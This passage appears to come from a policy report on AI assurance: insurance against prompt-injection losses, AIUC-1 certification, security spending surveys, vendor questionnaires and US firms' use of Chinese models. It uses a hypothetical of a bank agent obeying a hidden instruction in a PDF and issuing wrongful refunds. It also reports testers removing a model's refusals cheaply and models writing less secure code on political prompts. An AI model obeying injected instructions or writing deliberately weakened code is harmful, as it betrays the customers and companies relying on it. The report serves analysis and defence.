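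All these figures depend on the 4%, and insurers have little data to estimate it from. An insurer with 20 such policies would have a 44% chance of seeing no prompt injection claims in a year if no vendor had the control, and an 85% chance if every vendor had it, so it could learn very little from a year without claims. Car insurers can compare millions of drivers over decades, but agents have been in wide use for only a couple of years, and the models inside them change every few months.

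Rare disasters are even harder to price. Neely mentions the fear that a $20 coding agent could cause $200 million of damage. A one in 10,000 annual chance of that adds $20,000 to expected yearly losses, and a one in 1,000 chance adds $200,000, but no insurer has the data to know which is closer to the truth. Insurers therefore cap what they pay, and customers bear any losses above the cap.

The losses may also come at once. If the 20 vendors use the same model and an update makes that model easier to hijack, the insurer could face 20 claims in one week. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million at one company, but not thousands of losses caused by one AI provider's mistake. Certifying each agent does little to reduce this risk, since all 20 could have passed their tests before the update.

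### Do certificates reward paperwork?

The usual objection to certificates is that companies learn to produce the documents without changing the product. Zeltser points out that documents alone can satisfy some of AIUC-1's requirements on safety and society. The standard also doesn't define "AI agent", so vendors have a lot of freedom in choosing what to certify. Auditors can also end up checking other auditors' paperwork. For example, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)*, written for the Alliance's own AI controls, tells auditors to look for ISO 27001 or SOC 2 among the evidence.

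In Zeno.FM's podcast episode *AIUC-1*, AIUC and Schellman answer that a cheap auditor can't weaken the certificate, because an agent either passes thousands of simulated attacks or it doesn't. This is a good answer as far as the tests go, and the tests are the main advantage of AIUC-1 over ISO 42001. But AIUC still chooses the attacks and the pass mark.

AIUC also issues the certificate and sells the insurance, and it earns money from each step. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, defended independent testing to Fortune by saying that "it's not Toyota that does the car crash testing". The main American crash-test body, however, is a non-profit that is funded by many competing insurers and doesn't sell insurance itself. Zeltser compares AIUC to the credit rating agencies, whose customers paid for their own ratings and got inflated ones before the 2008 crisis. AIUC's founders reply that if they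 certify a dangerous agent, they will lose money on its insurance. The strength of that incentive depends on how much of the losses AIUC bears, and traditional insurers back the policies. If those insurers pay most of the claims, they have the strongest reason to check AIUC's tests.

A buyer can learn more from a certificate by reading the report behind it. Zeltser advises checking which agent, tools and model versions the audit covered, and asking for the latest quarterly test. A report on the vendor's previous agent would be nearly useless to the bank, because that agent had no refund tool.

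### Britain wants to certify the people who do the checking

The UK government is trying to deal with poor assurance by raising the quality of the people who provide it. In its September 2025 roadmap, it considered three options: certifying individual professionals, certifying their methods, and accrediting the firms they work for. It preferred to start with individuals because the standards that would define a good method or a good firm aren't mature enough.

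The government plans to work with a consortium of industry and professional bodies on a voluntary code of ethics, a list of the skills that assurers need, and guidance on what information companies should give them. These would be the basis for a later professional certification scheme. The government also promised £11 million for a fund to develop new assurance methods.

This order makes sense because a firm can't follow a standard that doesn't exist, and a code covering conflicts of interest would be useful even before anyone agrees on how to test an agent. It is slow, though, and the plan addresses only the supply of assurance. A British bank could use the scheme to find a competent assessor for its vendor's agent, but the plan wouldn't require the bank to look for one.

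## What companies ask for when they buy AI

In surveys, companies report growing budgets for AI security, and some send their suppliers long questionnaires about it. But when companies explain why they chose a model, they mostly mention how well it works and what it costs.

### Budgets for AI security

Thales, a French company that sells data security products, commissions a large yearly survey of security staff. In the 2025 edition, 73% of organisations were investing in security tools made for AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mounting GenAI Cyber Risks Spur Investment in AI Security*. Over two thirds had bought such tools from their cloud providers, three fifths from established security vendors and about half from start-ups. "Investing" included moving money within an existing budget, so perhaps even a company that paid its cloud provider a little extra for a filter could count.

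451 Research surveyed 3,120 people in security and IT management across 20 countries for the next edition, which Thales (2026) published in February. Their organisations all had annual revenue of at least $100 million, so the results leave out small companies. Of these organisations, 30% had a separate budget for AI security, up from 20% a year earlier, and 53% paid for it from their existing security budgets. If no organisation gave both answers, 83% were paying for AI security in some way, but this doesn't show growth from the earlier 73% because the questions were different. The 2026 results don't include where companies bought their tools.

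AI security ranked second among spending priorities, behind cloud security, though only a quarter of respondents put it in their top three. Respondents' organisations already had six AI security tools on average. They may not know what all of these tools do, since only 39% of respondents were confident that they understood their data security tools.

In Thales's survey, 70% of organisations named the speed of change in AI as one of their top three worries about AI. The question covered only AI-related worries, so respondents could not rank AI against ransomware or careless employees. The press release's headline, that 70% of organisations rank AI as the top data security risk, therefore overstates the concern.

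In March 2026, the consultancy BCG and the expert network GLG asked 302 heads of security how their spending would change. Half expected to spend more on application security, a likely source of money for guardrails. Only 38% expected to spend more on governance, risk and compliance, which ranked 16th. Neither category is specific to AI, but security departments may be less likely to fund AI governance software than guardrails. Gartner is more optimistic about governance. Its *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) predicts that large companies will use an average of ten governance, risk and compliance products by 2028, up from eight in 2025.

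Gartner (2026) expects companies to spend $2.8 billion on securing AI in 2026 and $4.8 billion in 2027. The 2026 figure includes $508 million for application security and $275 million for governance platforms, but nearly half of it is in a category called "other". Gartner expects spending on AI models and platforms to reach $64 billion in 2026, so companies would spend about four cents on securing AI for every dollar they spend on models and platforms. That may be enough, because checking text is cheap and the total doesn't include free filters.

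These surveys show who pays for AI security more clearly than who decides whether a system is safe enough to use. More than half of organisations use the ordinary security budget, so the head of security usually pays, but that person may not pick the model or approve the launch. Answers also vary with the respondent's job. In the Thales survey, 78% of chief executives and other top managers said their organisation's own on-premises systems had never been breached, compared with 58% of all respondents. A chief executive who hasn't heard about past breaches will see less reason to demand proof from suppliers.

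### Why companies pick one model over another

The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) surveyed 100 chief information officers (CIOs) in 15 industries for its 2025 report on how companies buy AI. The survey found that they had become much better at combining models to get the best mix of performance and cost. In the firm's next survey, 81% of companies were testing or using at least three model families, up from 68%, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Still Leads in Enterprise AI Arms Race*. CIOs consistently cited rapid gains in capability as a main reason for adopting Anthropic's models.

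Data security was one reason that more than a third of the companies preferred closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service or a partner's. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* lists the other reasons as faster improvement and a shortage of AI staff. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, including Promptfoo and Arena, so it has an interest in showing strong demand but less obvious reason to understate how much buyers care about safety.

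Data security can also be a reason to choose an open-weight model, which a company can run on its own servers without ever sending confidential data to the developer. But Deloitte estimates that closed models account for 60% to 70% of use among market leaders, partly because they protect sensitive data. This estimate is an impression from Deloitte's work with clients, not a survey result. Both groups of buyers probably care about their data but disagree about which kind of model protects it.

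Some buyers may also count safety as part of performance. If one model obeys hidden instructions less often than another, a bank's agent that runs on it will make fewer wrongful refunds, and the bank might just call that model better. Surveys that offer "performance" as a reason can't distinguish this kind of improvement from better coding ability.

### What questionnaires ask

The most widely applicable public questionnaire for AI suppliers is probably the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026), published in June. It extends a questionnaire that many cloud suppliers already fill in. Its questions follow the Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix*, a free list of 243 control objectives in 18 areas. A company can use the questions to assess itself or a supplier (Ramel, 2026, *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment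 Framework*).

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix* lists the nine kinds of threat the matrix covers. Two of them fit the bank's worries well. The hidden instruction in a fraudster's PDF would count as model manipulation, and showing one customer another's balance would count as disclosure of sensitive data. The wrong overdraft fee might count as a service failure, but a supplier could easily take that to mean the service being unavailable.

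A supplier's answers to the questionnaire are a self-assessment, so the buyer has to ask for evidence behind them to learn anything reliable. A template from GLACIS (2026), a vendor that markets to healthcare companies, is more explicit about this. It pairs each ordinary security check with one for AI, such as red teaming alongside penetration testing, and detection of invented answers alongside output filtering.

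The table shows four of the template's questions and the evidence GLACIS suggests for each. The last column adds what the bank would need to know about its customer-service agent.

| Question | Suggested evidence | What the bank should also ask |
|---|---|---|
| What stops the model from taking unauthorised actions? | Rules for access to tools and a list of capabilities | Does the payment system itself reject refunds above the limit? |
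| How does the model resist inputs designed to cause wrong answers? | Results of robustness tests | How many tests were there, and on which version? |
| How does the supplier limit and detect abuse? | Rate limits and detection rules | Who responds to an alarm at night? |
| Has the system undergone red teaming? | A report and a log of repairs | Who attacked it, with what tools and for how long? |

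This evidence is much better than a ticked box, but the supplier writes most of it. A configuration file shows that a filter is on but not how many attacks it catches. Suppliers answer the red-teaming question with "summary findings", so they could leave out an attack they never managed to fix. For incidents, a questionnaire can establish only that the supplier has a plan. If the bank wants to hear about an incident within 72 hours, as the US government does under its new clause, it has to put the deadline in the contract.

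GLACIS warns buyers that a SOC 2 report isn't enough for an AI system. The advice is sound, but GLACIS supports it with an IBM finding that companies using AI and automation extensively in their security work saved $2.2 million per breach. That finding is about AI that defends networks, so it doesn't help establish whether SOC 2 covers an AI agent's mistakes.

Nobody publishes how often buyers send these questionnaires or reject a supplier over the answers. A better sign of demand is that older questionnaires now include questions about AI. Many large companies already send suppliers a standard form called the SIG, which gained a section on AI risk in 2024, according to GLACIS. Suppliers will therefore get some AI questions even from buyers who didn't plan to ask about AI.

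### Three companies that chose Chinese models

On 20 November 2026, the chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published unusually detailed evidence of how companies choose models. The committees had spent seven months investigating American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They obtained documents, written answers, internal evaluation records and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The details in the table come from Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) and IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

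| Company | Chinese models | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen | An assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summaries of about 250,000 support cases and calls a day |
| Anysphere | A base model from Moonshot AI | The foundation of Composer 2, its own flagship model |
| DoorDash | 25 model families, each costing at least $5,000 to run | Various, including one model built into a larger system |

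The committees concluded that companies adopt Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones. The highest-placed American open-weight model came tenth in the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese ones. In July, DoorDash's co-founder Andy Fang said that the company's code-review system worked better with Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 than with American models alone, as the Chinese news site 观察者网 reported. The start-up Lindy dropped Anthropic's models entirely for DeepSeek's to cut costs, according to 中财网's *DoorDash等企业转用中国AI模型 大幅降低使用成本* (2026), though most companies mix models for different tasks instead of replacing them all.

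#### The chairmen's purpose

Both chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, are Republicans who want the government to limit Chinese technology and support an American alternative. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the press release that announced the findings, has a headline about China trying to get American companies "addicted". The chairmen compare the Chinese models to Huawei telecoms equipment, which American carriers kept buying because it was cheap and worked, until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. Their 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

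The politics matter more for the chairmen's warnings than for the facts about the three companies, because the companies supplied most of those facts themselves. If anything, the companies had reason to play down their dependence on Chinese models. DoorDash, for example, told the committees that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but that replacing the one inside a larger system could take up to six months.

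The figures on how common such models are need more caution. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading public repository over the previous year, but downloads don't show how many companies use a model. Students and hobbyists download models too, and one company may download a model many times or copy a single download to a thousand servers. The committees call the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive".

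#### How much weight did safety get?

Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favours a hard line on China, told Smalley that companies "will, as always, ignore security and safety issues" to reduce costs. The committees' evidence doesn't quite support that. The committees picked companies already known to use Chinese models, so the three cases can't show how many others considered these models and rejected them as unsafe. The cases also don't include a choice between two models that were equally cheap and capable but differed in safety, which would be the best test of how much a buyer values safety.

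The three companies also took some precautions. Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States, which the committees agree substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data directly to China. DoorDash had authorised the 25 model families it deployed, so it evidently had some form of approval, though this doesn't establish that its checks were good. In a letter to DoorDash on 31 July, Moolenaar and Garbarino asked for every safety test it had done on its Chinese models and a briefing from the employees responsible for AI infrastructure, software security, model evaluation, procurement, and legal or compliance review. At a company of that size, responsibility for choosing a safe model may be spread over all five groups.

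Some of the dangers the chairmen describe would also matter little to Airbnb as a customer. They cite an assessment that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese developer, can build complete cyberattacks by itself. For about $4,400, testers cut the share of dangerous requests the model refused from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. That is alarming for anyone criminals might attack, but a company that wants a model to summarise support calls has no reason to remove the safeguards, so it would gain little by paying more for a model whose safeguards nobody can remove. The committees also cite research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics. A buyer of coding tools has a much stronger reason to test for that, because the flaws would end up in its own software.

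A company that uses a cheap model can also have good protection. If Airbnb ran twelve checks on each of its assistant's 80,000 daily exchanges, at the earlier hypothetical price of $0.20 per thousand checks, it would spend $192 a day, or about $70,000 a year. A company could spend that and still save money by using a cheaper model. So the choice of model is weak evidence of how much a company spends on guardrails, monitoring or tests.

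#### Nobody to send the questionnaire to

Airbnb and DoorDash had no contract with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them. When a company buys software, suppliers answer its questionnaire because they want the sale, but a model downloaded for free comes with no such supplier. The company has to do all the testing itself or hire someone to do it, which could create business for sellers of evaluations. Spending surveys can miss these models altogether because the weights are free.

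Anysphere's customers had a supplier, but they learned that Composer 2 was based on Moonshot's model only after an independent developer identified it. The vendor of the bank's agent could likewise build on a Chinese model and sell the result under its own name. The chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product and where they came from. GLACIS already includes one in its template. The bank could ask for one today, and it would probably be the easiest question on the form for the vendor to answer.

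### Does safety win sales?

Anthropic should be the best place to look for evidence that safety helps sell AI, because no other large developer has made safety so central to its public image. A Fortune profile of the company has a section headed "Safety leads to sales". The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for its planned stock market listing, mentions its "commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility" to explain its unusual legal structure to investors. The passage does not address why customers pay for its models.

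Anthropic's IPO filing also offers customers a more ordinary reason to buy, which is lower cost. Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). The filing also counts 11,900 customers worth more than $100,000 each. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic plays down both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to pay real costs for safety. Anthropic would have less reason to do that if it believed safety was its main selling point, though investors may worry about those costs even if customers like the result.

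Customers also seem to notice when quality slips. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45% in the third quarter of 2026, much more slowly than before. Mowshowitz mainly blames a period when its models were less useful relative to competitors' models. He also mentions data retention issues with its Fable model, which suggests that buyers care about what happens to their data. Neither explanation implies that customers had begun to see Anthropic's models as less safe.

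inter.capital's *Meet the Father of Claude*, an article aimed at investors, makes a stronger claim. It credits Anthropic's legal structure and published safety research with making the company "the default choice" in financial services, law, defence and healthcare. It offers no customer or survey as support, and the claim about defence is hard to square with the Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic over two safety limits. The article itself puts coding first among Claude's selling points.

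Public cases of a company cancelling an AI purchase because the seller lacked an evaluation or a guardrail are much harder to find than cases of a company blocking AI it considers unsafe. That may be partly because the seller wants to avoid embarrassment and the buyer may want to negotiate again next year, so neither gains from publicity. Companies do sometimes block AI for other safety reasons. In November 2026, United Airlines decided to stop its customers from using AI agents, citing cyber threats, The Record reported. United was protecting its own systems from other people's agents rather than rejecting a product it had been offered.

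### Banks, hospitals and everyone else

Differences between industries are also hard to measure with surveys. Only 500 of the 3,120 people in the 2026 Thales survey worked in healthcare or financial services, so its overall figures mostly reflect less regulated employers. The survey included 255 people in retail and 251 in manufacturing, where large companies evidently buy AI security too, even without a regulator asking about it.

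Banks differ mainly because they have to explain their choices to examiners. If a bank used Qwen to answer customers, as Airbnb does, it couldn't show examiners a supplier's answers or a right to audit. It would need its own tests and records, and that work might cost much of what it saved on the model. A regulated company could still choose an open-weight model, but the price advantage would have to be larger.

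In the United States, a hospital can't buy from a vendor that will handle patient records on its behalf unless the vendor signs a contract covering safeguards and the reporting of breaches. That contract doesn't require a test of whether an AI agent gives bad medical advice. A regulator may examine that question if the software counts as a medical device, but a scheduling assistant or a tool that drafts letters could avoid both a contractual test and a regulator's review. Hospitals are therefore likely to be stricter than retailers about privacy, but not necessarily about how an AI system behaves.

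The chairmen propose keeping Chinese models out of high-risk operations in critical infrastructure, which the US government defines to include finance and healthcare. If Congress agreed, some banks and hospitals would have to reject suppliers because of where their models came from. They could still use an American model that nobody had tested for prompt injection.
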